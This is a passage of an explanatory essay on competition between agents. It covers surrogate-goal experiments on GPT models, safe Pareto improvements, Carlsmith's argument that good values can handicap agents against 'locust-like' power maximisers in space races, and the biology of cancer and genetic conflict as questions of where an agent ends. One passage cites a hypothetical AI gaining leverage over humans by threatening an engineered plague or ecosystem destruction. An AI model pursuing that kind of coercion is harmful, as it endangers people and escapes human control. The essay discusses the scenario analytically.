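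Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way, using 101 written scenarios that each had an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money. They wanted a model to give in to both equally often. Two methods worked much better than simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal. One trained the model further on examples. The other had it detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation in a separate prompt. Both were about equally accurate, but the method with separate prompts had fewer side effects.

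The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were several generations old when the paper appeared. Some models initially refused to give in to any threat, and others gave in even to pointless ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could test anything. The scenarios had no real opponent, so they tested whether an agent can behave as if it had a surrogate goal, but not whether Alice would believe that it has one and change her threat.

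Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that don't require anyone to inspect a rival's reasoning. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway, and each can send its navy or just announce its claim. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. Each country hopes for the 5, so they can't agree on a fixed settlement.

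They agree instead to write down their choices and turn them over at the same time. If both papers say "announce", each country gets 3.2. If only one says "navy", that country gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both say "navy", each gets −4. Every payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the incentives are the same, and the countries should choose as they would have done anyway. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last outcome, which doesn't fit its own formula but is still better than −10.)

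The countries get the extra value from arrangements that neither would choose alone, such as a lottery for control of the whole seaway. But the worst result on paper still means a 50% chance of a real war. Other countries can check afterwards whether each side did what the papers required, so courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce the agreement.

The method assumes that people will play the game on paper exactly as they would play the real one, but a government might be bolder when the worst outcome is −4. Finding an improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete if the players can only promise not to take certain actions, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

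Agents may also have reasons to refuse. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study computer programs that can read one another and renegotiate if the default outcome is bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk says they found conditions under which each agent would want to take part. These include assumptions about what agents expect a rival to do if it refuses, and an ability to check what a rival would have done in other circumstances. The Center also notes that an agent may demand more once it knows that failing to agree will be less harmful.

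We can see this problem by replacing the disaster in Dai's game with a coin toss for the prize. If both players have B's preferences, A still presses, and both are better off because A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 80% and B's rises from zero to 20%.

But with the original preferences, A would no longer surrender. Pressing would be worth 2.8 to it, and B's chance of winning would fall from 100% to 20%. B would therefore agree to the change only if A promised to act as though the disaster were still possible, and A would then surrender as before. Safe Pareto improvements of this kind are meant to leave each side's bargaining power unchanged, so they can't restore what A lost through its caution.

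## Scruples, dependants and growth for its own sake

In Wei Dai's button game, a player lost the prize by being cautious. An agent's values can also handicap it in more ordinary ways, by ruling out methods that work or by making it spend resources on something other than winning. Carlsmith treats these handicaps as a kind of tax. AI researchers speak of an "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make an AI pursue the goals people want it to have. Carlsmith argues that even if alignment took no extra resources, good goals could still handicap an AI because of what they require.

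### Moral constraints

Carlsmith's example is an imaginary AI that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It is willing to lie, cheat and steal to get resources, while a rival with good values may not be.

Suppose the firm and the charity value the patent equally and compete in the lottery-like Tullock contest. The firm is willing to mislead patients about the risks of its trials, which makes each unit of its effort count 1.5 times as much as the charity's. Both sides then make the same effort, and the firm wins 60% of the time. The odds would be even if the charity valued the patent 1.5 times as much as the firm does, so having more at stake can offset the disadvantage of having scruples.

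Fairly free societies have done well against dictatorships, which some people find reassuring. Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers about a hundred years and only a few of the possible political systems. A more oppressive system that nobody has tried might be more competitive.

One reply is that being trustworthy brings allies. A hospital network as strong as either side might join the charity because it trusts the charity with its patients. If each of the three then makes the same fixed effort, the charity's side wins 57% of the time despite the firm's dishonest methods. paulfchristiano expects many arrangements for sharing resources to work much better among people who trust one another to be basically cooperative. But a dishonest firm can behave well while others are watching, so scruples bring an advantage only if potential allies can recognise them, for instance from a record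 of honesty when cheating would have been safe.

A majority can also restrain an unscrupulous minority instead of copying it. For example, regulators and hospitals could stop the firm's trials. When the two sides are equal, restraint works only if outsiders are willing to step in.

### Dependants

An agent that cares about fragile beings has to spend resources protecting them. If the firm and the charity each have a budget of 100, and the charity must keep 20 for its village clinics, it has 80 left to compete with. Its chance of winning falls to 44% if both spend all they can.

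Dependants also give a rival something to threaten. paulfchristiano imagines an AI that cares only about paperclips and gains an advantage over humans by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they rely on. If an AI's goal is to do what a particular person wants, it also needs that person alive to find out what they want.

The handicap is smaller than it may seem, because those who need protection don't have to compete themselves. A parent who hires a security guard to protect their children depends on the guard's strength, not the children's. Carlsmith uses this example to distinguish the labour, the values that direct it and the things those values protect. He thinks biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but human values need not lose, since capable machines might work on their behalf.

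The rival may be vulnerable too, because values built into machines depend on complicated infrastructure. paulfchristiano isn't sure whether this is a greater or smaller liability than depending on an ecosystem. As a last resort, humans could go into cold storage and revive after the danger has passed. He thinks this would work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy if it were.

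### Persuasion, reflection and changing values

If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, a rival can defeat it without harming Paul, by changing what he wants. The AI could protect him by letting him talk to others only under strict supervision. But people may accept physical isolation more readily than losing contact with other people, so paulfchristiano thinks Paul's openness to influence could be a worse weakness than his physical fragility.

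People may also be easier to persuade of some values than of others. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might spread more easily than subtle values, and supporters of the subtle values couldn't copy that advantage. In paulfchristiano's most extreme case, a computer searches through possible arguments until it finds one that converts people to the ideology. But he doesn't want to block all persuasion, because he endorses some of the arguments that have changed people's values. An agent that nobody can persuade is safe from manipulation, but good arguments can't correct its mistakes.

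Thinking carefully also takes time. Carlsmith suggests that less reflective agents might have an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on his talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, which could disadvantage people who first want to decide what the probes should do.

The best reply is to gain flexible influence first and decide how to use it later. In a race across space, this may put an agent at very little disadvantage. Suppose it launches its probes at once, at 99.5% of the speed of light, then thinks for a thousand years and sends its conclusions after them by radio. The message will overtake any probe whose destination is more than about 200,000 light-years away, roughly twice the width of our galaxy. At closer destinations, the message will arrive less than a thousand years after the probe.

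Launching late can even be an advantage while technology is improving. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that on a journey of a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. Waiting doesn't help an agent whose rival has also waited and has the same technology.

An agent that decides later still has to make sure that its probes will obey it. More generally, an agent that wants its successors to share its values has to use some of its resources to check them, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip this. If both sides start with equal resources that would otherwise grow by 5% a year, and one side spends a tenth of its income on such checks, the other will have 1.6 times as much after a century.

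paulfchristiano considers value drift the most obvious and important way in which strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future had no clear way to make later generations share them. But a noble who wanted later generations to choose for themselves only had to help civilisation survive.

He isn't very worried about ordinary drift between human generations, partly because his own values came from earlier generations giving way to later ones. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within sixty years of his writing, which would make the next handover optional. Machines can easily prevent some kinds of drift by keeping redundant copies of their instructions. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that at least two are wrong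 is about three in a trillion. Redundancy protects against copying errors, but not against a machine that has found reasons to change its goals.

A careless agent could also win the contest without achieving its original goal, because its successors may control most of the resources but use them for purposes as foreign to it as its rival's.

These handicaps don't all favour bad values. Carlsmith admits that his argument is a little unfair because he can choose the rival. A rival with bad values could also have moral rules it won't break or fragile beings it wants to protect. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over one's own, but a rival with those values may never appear.

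### A rival that wants the waste

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways competition can go wrong. In one, competition leaves every participant worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries may build large arsenals because each fears the other, although both would rather have smaller ones and spend the money elsewhere. Since both would gain from an agreement, they can in principle solve the problem by making one. He is optimistic about avoiding many such cases, though agreements may be hard to reach and enforce.

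In the other, a rival values the thing an agreement would prevent. Carlsmith's example is *locust-like values*, which favour consuming resources and growing as fast as possible for its own sake. He later regretted the name because it makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximiser" instead.

Suppose a locust-like agent arrives in a new galaxy and can reach the next one 1% sooner by burning everything in this one. An agent that wanted to make paperclips wouldn't do that unless competition forced it to, because it could turn the galaxy into paperclips instead. It could therefore agree with a rival that both would slow down. The locust-like agent has no reason to agree, since it wants to burn the galaxy anyway. If agents could easily attack one another in space, it would have no reason to limit its weapons either.

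### Two players and two galaxies

Dai offers a simple model of a race for resources in which two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy. They compete for a second galaxy by using up parts of the first, and each gets a share of the second equal to its share of the total used up. If A uses up *a* and B uses up *b*, A ends up with (0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

As in a Tullock contest, A stops spending when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B is in the same position, so each spends 0.25 of a galaxy. They split the second galaxy equally, and each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, whereas each would have had a whole galaxy if they had agreed not to race.

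We can change the model so that A places no value on what it keeps of the first galaxy. A then spends its entire half. B's best reply satisfies 0.5/(0.5 + *b*)² = 1, so B spends 0.207. A gets about 71% of the second galaxy, although the two players started with the same resources and are equally good at using them.

A ends up with 0.71 of a galaxy, less than the 0.75 an ordinary player would have, because it burned everything it had. But B has only 0.59, and A can use its lead in the next race. If the players go on to compete for a third and a fourth galaxy, and B treats each race as the last, A gets 84% of the third and 92% of the fourth. B never has more than about 0.62 of a galaxy, however many there are. Two ordinary players who agreed not to race would each gain half of every new galaxy.

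The altered A is milder than a locust-like agent, because it has no use for its half of the first galaxy but doesn't insist on burning it. B could therefore offer it three quarters of the second galaxy in exchange for that half. A would have 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 0.71, and B would have 1.25 instead of 0.59. A true locust-like agent would refuse to give up its half unburned, but it might still accept 71% of the second galaxy without a fight, which would save B the 0.207 it would otherwise spend. So Carlsmith is right that B can't persuade such an agent to stop the burning, but the two might still agree to divide the territory if B accepted the smaller share.

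### How selection could favour locusts

The altered model assumes that a player with such values exists. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes how such values might arise without anybody designing them. He imagines colonists who travel in "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while and then launch more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed oasis, that colonies decide for themselves what to do, and that colonists' values vary or can change.

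The descendants of the fastest travellers will then make up the leading edge of the expansion. If colonists there could still grow in number, some could give up part of that growth for more speed and pull ahead of the rest. This remains possible until the colonists are going so fast that, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. By that point, the colonists at the edge mainly value whatever keeps them there.

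Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Resources that can't support rapid growth would survive, though few colonists would stay behind to use them. He was partly trying to explain how a wave of colonists could have passed our region of space and left so much in it apparently unused.

In this model, competition changes what the competitors want. Carlsmith describes a similar pressure in general terms. An agent that starts to value money or power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that stops collecting them once it has enough, so selection can gradually push agents towards locust-like values.

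The conclusion depends on Hanson's assumptions, and he acknowledges that he has given little thought to slower waves of colonists with different preferences, or to the possibility of colonies establishing property rights. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of behaviour among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate at a crucial time. Sandberg adds that selection has little time to work if probes travel very long distances between stops. Hanson's colonists make many short journeys, so their values have many generations to change, whereas settlement by longer journeys would need only a few generations.

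### What extra spending buys

Dai's model assumes that twice the spending always counts twice as much. In a race through space, the extra spending may count for much less, because nothing can travel faster than light. Sandberg considers a civilisation that turns a fraction *f* of some mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect conversion, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light.

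Converting half the mass into energy gets the probes to 87% of the speed of light. Converting 90% gets them to 99.5%, and converting 99% gets them to 99.995%. Converting 99% instead of 90% makes the probes only about 0.5% faster but leaves a tenth as many. Faster probes are also harder to stop. To stop from 94% of the speed of light, a probe with a perfect engine must weigh about six times as much as its payload, and to stop from 99.5%, about twenty times as much.

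We can represent these diminishing returns by raising each player's spending to the power of 0.1 before comparing the two. The player that doesn't value what it keeps still spends its whole half galaxy, about twenty times as much as its rival, but now wins only 57% of the second galaxy.

| Players | Spending by A and B | A's share of the new galaxy | What A and B have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary, no race | 0 and 0 | 50% | 1.00 and 1.00 |
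| Both ordinary, racing | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| A doesn't value what it keeps | 0.5 and 0.207 | 71% | 0.71 and 0.59 |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 0.5 and 0.024 | 57% | 0.57 and 0.90 |

However, even a small gain in speed could decide the contest if the first to arrive takes the whole galaxy. Sandberg finds that when each side can see what the other is doing, the side with more resources can send equally heavy probes to the same places slightly faster and win them all. A locust-like agent that puts more resources into launching would have the same advantage. But collisions with dust and heat from interstellar gas may set a maximum safe speed, and once both sides can reach it, extra energy would make neither side faster.

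The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts everything more than about 16 billion light-years away permanently out of reach. If racing takes few resources, an agent that wants to use its galaxies can race as hard as a locust-like one until there are none left to claim, and then start using the ones it has.

Whether it can keep them depends on whether attack or defence is easier. The commenter who raised the probe race puts the probability that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Invasion ships can't count on finding equipment at their destination to help them stop, so they have to carry fuel for braking. They then need more fuel at the start of the journey to accelerate that fuel.

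Sandberg also mentions that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could defend itself by threatening to destroy its own resources if invaded, so that the invader couldn't recover what it had used in the attack. He notes that this wouldn't deter an invader with goals other than getting resources. A rival that wanted matter burned, regardless of who burned it, might even welcome the threat.

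Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that defence has the advantage in space. Easy defence would also protect a locust-like agent in the galaxies it reached first. But it would limit that agent's gains to what it could win in the race, so the value of a little extra speed matters more.

### The dangers of control

If some values do have a built-in advantage, Carlsmith suggests preventing or restraining the competition that rewards them. A government might forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or limit space colonisation, population growth, technological progress and military power. He compares such measures to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

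People who propose such control usually imagine their favourite version, but they might get a worse one. It could become a tyranny, or it could be incompetent and protect those in charge from anyone with a better idea. It would have to stop dangerous competition among its own members without stopping people from learning and changing their minds. It might also leave a civilisation unprepared for aliens that had never limited their own competition, though Carlsmith guesses that none are within reach.

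The case for accepting these risks depends partly on how bad a world shaped by unrestrained competition would be. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates the kinds of beings we value. Carlsmith allows that such a world might keep some good things. Its inhabitants would need great intelligence to build spaceships and compete with one another, and they would also be conscious if any sufficiently intelligent and self-aware agent is. He is less confident that love or concern for the weak would survive, because competition mainly rewards cooperating with those who have something to offer.

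The commenter estimates that doing nothing about locust-like agents might lose about 20% of the future's expected value. On that estimate, a system of control with a one in five chance of destroying everything of value would be no better than having no control. The estimate could be too low, because locust-like agents would keep what they reached first even if defence were easy, or too high, because such agents may never arise.

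Carlsmith concludes that, despite the risks, the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. This restraint has to begin before a locust-like agent becomes as strong as its competitors, because if no third party can intervene, neither of two equal sides is strong enough to restrain the other.

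## The human body as one agent or many

A human body can lose control of the cells it produces, just as an agent may have successors that do not share its values. When a cell divides, its descendants can differ from it, and some differences make cells multiply at the body's expense. We have treated a boxer as one contestant throughout, but whether that is right depends on which of the things inside him are parts of him and how much those parts work together.

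### What a body contains

Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues estimate in *The human cell count and size distribution* (2023) that a 70 kg man has about 36 trillion cells, a 60 kg woman about 28 trillion and a ten-year-old child about 17 trillion. About 29 trillion of the man's cells are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus. But the number of cells of a given type is a poor guide to their importance. Skeletal muscle cells make up about half the weight of the man's cells, but fewer than one in 50,000 of his nucleated cells.

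The same man also carries about 38 trillion bacteria, nearly all of them in his colon (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016, *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*). Together they weigh only about 0.2 kg. The popular claim that bacteria outnumber human cells ten to one goes back to a one-sentence calculation from the 1970s, which assumed that the whole digestive tract was as full of bacteria as the colon. The true ratio is close to one to one, and the number of bacteria varies too much between people to say which kind of cell is usually more numerous. A bowel movement removes a quarter to a third of the colon's contents, or roughly ten trillion bacteria, without making the man weaker. Those bacteria are about a seventh of all the human and bacterial cells in his body.

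Apart from red blood cells, nearly all human cells also contain mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, one of which came to live inside another single-celled organism more than a billion years ago. Human mitochondria still have their own DNA, with 37 genes, but a person whose mitochondria all stopped working would die within minutes.

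### Why body cells cooperate

A liver cell works for the rest of the body and leaves no descendants outside it. Natural selection can favour this for the same reason that it can favour helping relatives. A gene that makes its carrier give up offspring can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is what the carrier loses, *b* is what its relatives gain, and *r* is relatedness, the chance that a relative has the same gene, inherited from a common ancestor.

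*Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes two features of development that biologists often use to explain why cells cooperate. First, a body grows from a single cell, so all its cells have the same genes, apart from new mutations. Their relatedness, *r*, is therefore 1, and selection favours any sacrifice that adds more to the body's reproduction than it takes away. Second, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm separate early from the rest. From then on, a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation only as copies in those eggs or sperm.

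Starting again from one cell also exposes uncooperative mutants. If a mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the child inherits it. Mutant cells that did well by exploiting cooperative neighbours are now surrounded only by other mutants, and a body made entirely of them is likely to fail.

Relatedness is slightly lower in the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*. Its amoebae live separately but can gather into a stalk with spores at the top. The cells in the stalk die, while those that become spores can reproduce. In the wild, relatedness among the gathered cells averages 0.98. This is high enough for selection to favour dying in the stalk, but strains that get more than their share of the spores can still spread.

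Many animals lack one or both of these safeguards. Some strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* reproduce only by splitting in two, and laboratories have kept them for decades with no obvious loss of health. Howe and colleagues conclude that biologists need to rethink the idea that bodies are free of conflict. A single-celled start helps to explain why human cells cooperate, but other animals can evidently function as one body without it.

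Biologists use the term *major transitions* for the steps by which independent living things became parts of larger ones. Genes joined in cells, bacteria became mitochondria, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, distinguish *fraternal* transitions, which unite relatives, from *egalitarian* ones, which unite unrelated partners. Relatives can give up reproducing, as liver cells and worker bees do, if others pass on the genes they share, but unrelated partners must each keep reproducing. The human body came from both kinds of transition, because its cells are related to one another but not to the mitochondria inside them.

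*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* argues that there was no conflict when multicellular bodies first evolved, because they were small groups of clones. Conflict became important later, when bodies grew large and lived for decades, because such bodies need far more cell divisions and each division can introduce a mutation.

### Cancer

Cancer begins when mutations free a cell from the controls on its division. Its descendants inherit those mutations and may acquire others. Those that divide faster or better withstand the immune system leave more copies, so natural selection acts among the cells of one body. A cancer cell and a healthy cell may be almost identical genetically, but their relatedness at the mutated gene is zero, so selection on that gene no longer favours restraint.

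Howe and colleagues suggest calling cancer cells "short-sighted" cheats, because they succeed inside the body but usually die with it. A single cell needs about 30 doublings to produce a billion cells, which form a tumour of roughly a cubic centimetre. Ten more doublings would produce a trillion, usually more than a patient can survive. Real tumours go through more divisions because many cells die, but they still have only years or decades to adapt. The body's defences have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Selection within a tumour can favour faster spread or drug resistance, but there isn't enough time for it to produce anything as complex as an eye.

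A few cancers have escaped this limit. One kind spreads between dogs when living tumour cells pass from one to the other during mating. All these tumours descend from the cells of one dog that died thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours by biting each other, and some clams catch cancer from cancer cells in the seawater.

In a new host, a tumour cell is foreign tissue, like a transplanted kidney. Tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils partly avoid rejection by displaying fewer of the surface molecules that immune cells use to recognise foreign tissue. The dog cancer has also taken mitochondria from its hosts several times. It now lives much like a parasite, and there is little more reason to count it as part of its host than to count a tapeworm as part of its host.

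### Genes that spread at the body's expense

Each egg or sperm normally receives one of the body's two copies of every gene, with an even chance of getting either, so a gene can usually increase its number of descendants only by helping the body have more offspring. *Meiotic drive* genes are passed to more than half of the offspring. In house mice, a group of linked genes called the *t* haplotype disables sperm that don't carry it, so a male with one copy may pass it to 90% or more of his offspring.

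Such a gene can spread even if it does its carriers considerable harm. Suppose carriers of either sex pass a gene to 90% of their offspring but have 40% fewer offspring. The gene reaches 54 out of 60 offspring, whereas an ordinary gene would reach 50 out of 100, so it becomes more common while it is rare.

Other genes spread within the genome. Transposons are stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Nearly half of human DNA comes from them, although very few can still move.

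Mitochondria cause a different conflict because usually only mothers pass them on. In plants that produce both pollen and seeds, a mitochondrial mutation that stops the plant from making pollen can spread if the plant then makes even slightly more seeds. This hurts genes in the nucleus, which are passed on through pollen as well as seeds. In many species, some nuclear genes have evolved to restore pollen production.

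Queller and Strassmann give several reasons why such conflicts usually stay small. Most genes can't favour the offspring that carry copies of them, because they can't detect which offspring those are. When one gene spreads by harming the body, many other genes leave fewer copies, so selection favours any of them that suppress it. The nucleus also has far more genes than the mitochondria, so a useful mutation is more likely to arise there. Some conflict still remains, even in the most ordinary organisms.

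### Mother and fetus

A pregnant woman and her fetus have different genes and depend on the same food. In *Genetic Conflicts in Human Pregnancy* (1993), the evolutionary biologist David Haig argued that selection on the mother's genes favours the fetus taking a different amount than selection on the fetus's genes does.

Suppose that some extra food would raise the fetus's expected number of descendants by 1, but lower the combined total for the mother's later children by *c*. A gene in the mother has an even chance of being in each child, so selection on that gene favours giving the food only if *c* is less than 1. A gene that the fetus inherited from its mother is certainly in the fetus and has an even chance of being in each later child, so selection on that gene favours taking the food if *c* is less than 2.

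For a gene from the father, the limit on *c* depends on how many of the later children are also his. If all of them are, the limit is 2, as for the mother's genes. If half are, each later child has on average a one in four chance of carrying the gene, so selection favours taking the food if *c* is less than 4. If none are, selection favours taking the food however much it harms them.

For most genes, both parents' copies are active. In an *imprinted* gene, one copy is silent because of chemical marks it received in the egg or sperm. Selection can therefore favour different levels of activity depending on which parent a copy came from.

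The best-known example involves two genes in mice. The fetus uses only its father's copy of *Igf2*, which produces a growth factor, and only its mother's copy of *Igf2r*, which produces a receptor that removes that growth factor. When researchers disabled the father's copy of *Igf2*, the pups weighed about 60% of normal at birth. Disabling the mother's copy had no effect, since it was already silent. Pups without a working maternal copy of *Igf2r* were at least a quarter heavier than normal and usually died around birth. They could survive if they also lacked the growth factor, which supports the idea that the receptor's main function in the fetus is to remove it.

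These results fit Haig's theory well, because the father's gene increases growth and the mother's restrains it. The evidence in humans is more mixed. The father's copy of *IGF2* is usually the only active one, and babies in whom both copies are active often grow unusually large. But in most people both copies of the receptor gene are active, so humans seem to lack the mother's half of the conflict found in mice.

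Haig also applied the theory to hormones. The placenta, most of whose cells carry the fetus's genes, releases hormones that make the mother's body respond less to insulin, leaving more sugar in her blood for the fetus. Her body compensates by making more insulin. As in a contest between equals, both sides can produce much more of their hormones with little effect on her blood sugar. But a mother who can't make enough insulin develops diabetes, which is dangerous for the fetus as well.

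### Are the competing parts agents?

A gene that disables rival sperm isn't an agent in the sense used here, because crediting it with a goal would not improve our predictions. We can already predict its spread from how it affects sperm and how many offspring its carriers have. Biologists often call such genes "selfish", but as Howe and colleagues acknowledge, this is a convention of their field. Haig's argument is also about what selection favours, not what a mother or her fetus wants, and the mother may want above all for the child to thrive.

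It is harder to say whether cells are agents, since an immune cell chasing a bacterium seems to have a goal. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues list five properties of a biological agent. It maintains a boundary with its surroundings, is driven to maintain and repair itself, can respond to the same situation in more than one way, forms relations with other agents, and sometimes does things unrelated to survival. They think some cells in a developing animal strongly resemble agents, but that none is an *independent* agent at any stage, because cells in an animal are social throughout their lives. They study cancer as a possible exception, since cancer cells can leave a multicellular group and form new groups.

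### Four ways to decide what belongs to a body

One way to decide what belongs to a body is by shared genes. In 1852 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley proposed that an individual is everything that comes from a single fertilised egg. *Life is not easily bounded* (Skillings 2017) describes how Daniel Janzen later applied this idea to dandelions, which often reproduce by cloning. For Janzen, the clones scattered across a field are a single plant, like a large tree without a trunk. By the same reasoning, identical twins boxing each other would be one contestant. The dog that had the first transmissible tumour cells would still be alive, because descendants of those cells live in thousands of other dogs.

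The rule also has to go by a cell's descent rather than its genes, because red blood cells have no nucleus and therefore no nuclear genes.

Another test is whether the parts reproduce as a unit. An egg carries its mitochondria into the next generation, for example. Douglas and Inkpen, in *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions*, contrast mitochondria with most microbes, which a host can gain or lose during its life. But by this test an ordinary tumour belongs to the body as much as the liver does, since neither can reach the next generation on its own.

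The philosopher Thomas Pradeu instead uses the immune system to decide what belongs to an organism. On his account, an organism includes everything that interacts closely with its other parts and that its immune system tolerates, wherever it came from. This makes many gut bacteria parts of the person they live in, and it allows parts to come and go. In 1998, surgeons in Lyon gave a man a hand from a dead donor. The hand would have counted as part of him while drugs kept his immune system from attacking it, but not after he stopped taking them and his body rejected it.

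Autoimmune disease is a problem for a strict version of this rule. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, but it seems wrong to say that those cells had stopped being part of the patient.

Queller and Strassmann define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. They put cooperation and conflict on separate scales because both can be high or both can be low. Oxpeckers, for example, help water buffalo by eating their ticks but also peck at their wounds. Interaction alone doesn't make two living things one organism. If it did, a malaria parasite would be part of its victim. Doing an organ's job isn't enough either. One marine crustacean destroys a fish's tongue and takes its place, but it also stunts the fish's growth and can damage its gills, so Queller and Strassmann count it as a parasite.

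They add that the parts must have *evolved* to benefit one another. A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is cooperating in a sense, but selection never favoured helping cuckoos, so the two don't form an organism. For the same reason, producing waste that is useful to us may not be enough to make gut bacteria part of the human organism.

The table below applies the four criteria to a gut bacterium, a mitochondrion, an ordinary tumour and a fetus to judge whether each is part of the person it is in. Not all the verdicts come from the people who proposed the criteria.

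| Criterion | Gut bacterium | Mitochondrion | Tumour | Fetus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared genes | No | No by its DNA, yes by descent from the egg | Yes, apart from its mutations | No, only about half are the mother's |
| Reproduction as a unit | Usually not | Yes, through the mother | Yes, unless it can spread to new hosts | No, it is the offspring |
| Immune tolerance | Yes, while tolerated | Yes | Yes, until the immune system attacks it | Yes, during pregnancy |
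| High cooperation, low conflict | Probably not | Yes | No | Probably not |

The criteria give the most consistent results for the mitochondrion, although it began as a separate organism. They differ most on the tumour, which three of them include and only the last clearly excludes. The results for the gut bacterium and the fetus depend mainly on whether immune tolerance is enough for inclusion.

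Some of the uncertain verdicts could change with better evidence. Queller and Strassmann say that future research has to measure how much animals and their microbes cooperate and conflict. For now, they rely on features that usually make cooperation unlikely. For example, gut bacteria are very diverse, and parents don't pass most of them on. But *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* points out that their definition doesn't depend on how an organism inherits its parts. If a gut bacterium turned out to have evolved to help its host with almost no conflict, it would count as part of the organism, wherever the host had picked it up.

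### One criterion, several, or a matter of degree

The best case for a single criterion starts with the need to count offspring. Natural selection works through differences in their number, so biologists can't say which variant is doing better until they know what counts as one. Queller and Strassmann's definition is a strong candidate because it can explain why the other definitions so often seem right. Shared genes and joint reproduction are among the main causes of cooperation, so they usually accompany it. But cooperation can also arise in other ways, and *Beyond society* (2009) concludes that an organism doesn't need high relatedness, development from a single cell or parts from the same species. Aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria in their cells can't live without each other and have no known serious conflict, so Queller and Strassmann count them as one organism.

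Douglas and Inkpen give a further reason to be strict. Some biologists treat an animal and all its microbes as one unit, a *holobiont*, because the microbes affect how the animal develops and behaves. But a honeybee's holobiont includes microbes that make no difference to the bee and leaves out the flowers the bee depends on. Douglas and Inkpen argue that a scientific category should be unambiguous and pick out what matters causally, and that the individual host does this better than the holobiont.

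Skillings thinks there are several kinds of individual because biologists need them for different purposes. A biologist studying the evolution of dandelions may have good reason to count a whole clone as one individual, while someone studying how dandelions compete for light in a lawn has to count each plant, because each shades its neighbours. Both can know every fact about the lawn and still give different numbers, so more research wouldn't show either to be wrong. This is the strongest argument for several criteria. It doesn't show that every criterion is useful, so Douglas and Inkpen's complaint about holobionts could still be right.

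The argument that individuality comes in degrees is based on evolution. Bodies evolved from looser groups of cells, and there was probably no generation in which a group suddenly became an individual. In 1912 Julian Huxley wrote that in real living systems independence is never absolute and harmony never perfect. *Contextual organismality* adds that we shouldn't assume a group's levels of cooperation and conflict are fixed, since ecological conditions can make it more or less of an organism. For instance, a gut bacterium may be harmless in the colon but cause a fatal infection if it gets into the blood.

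These positions are partly compatible, since we could choose a criterion to suit the question and accept that things meet it to different degrees. For a contest, cooperation and conflict seem the most relevant, because effort that the parts use against one another can't be used against a rival. But high cooperation and low conflict don't make something an agent. An oak is an organism, though we can predict what it will do without crediting it with beliefs, and a firm can be an agent even if its employees are unrelated and compete for promotion.

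The boxer counts as one agent during a fight, leaving aside whether one mind can be divided and whether mathematics can define an agent's boundary. We can predict his punches from what he wants and what he thinks his opponent will do, and treating his cells as having their own goals would not improve the predictions. If he has a small tumour, it will probably make no difference over twelve rounds, but over the next ten years the competition between its cells and the rest of his body may affect what happens to him more than anything he wants.

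## Formal tests for where an agent begins and ends

We counted the boxer as one agent because his goals predict his punches better than his cells do. That was a judgement about which prediction is more useful, so two observers might disagree. Researchers have proposed more exact tests, some of which are calculations. Five are worth comparing because they start from different properties and don't always identify the same agents.

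### Predicting by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from its physical properties, from its design, or from its beliefs and desires. He called the last the *intentional stance*. A system is an agent by this test if crediting it with goals predicts its behaviour well, which is close to the definition we have used.

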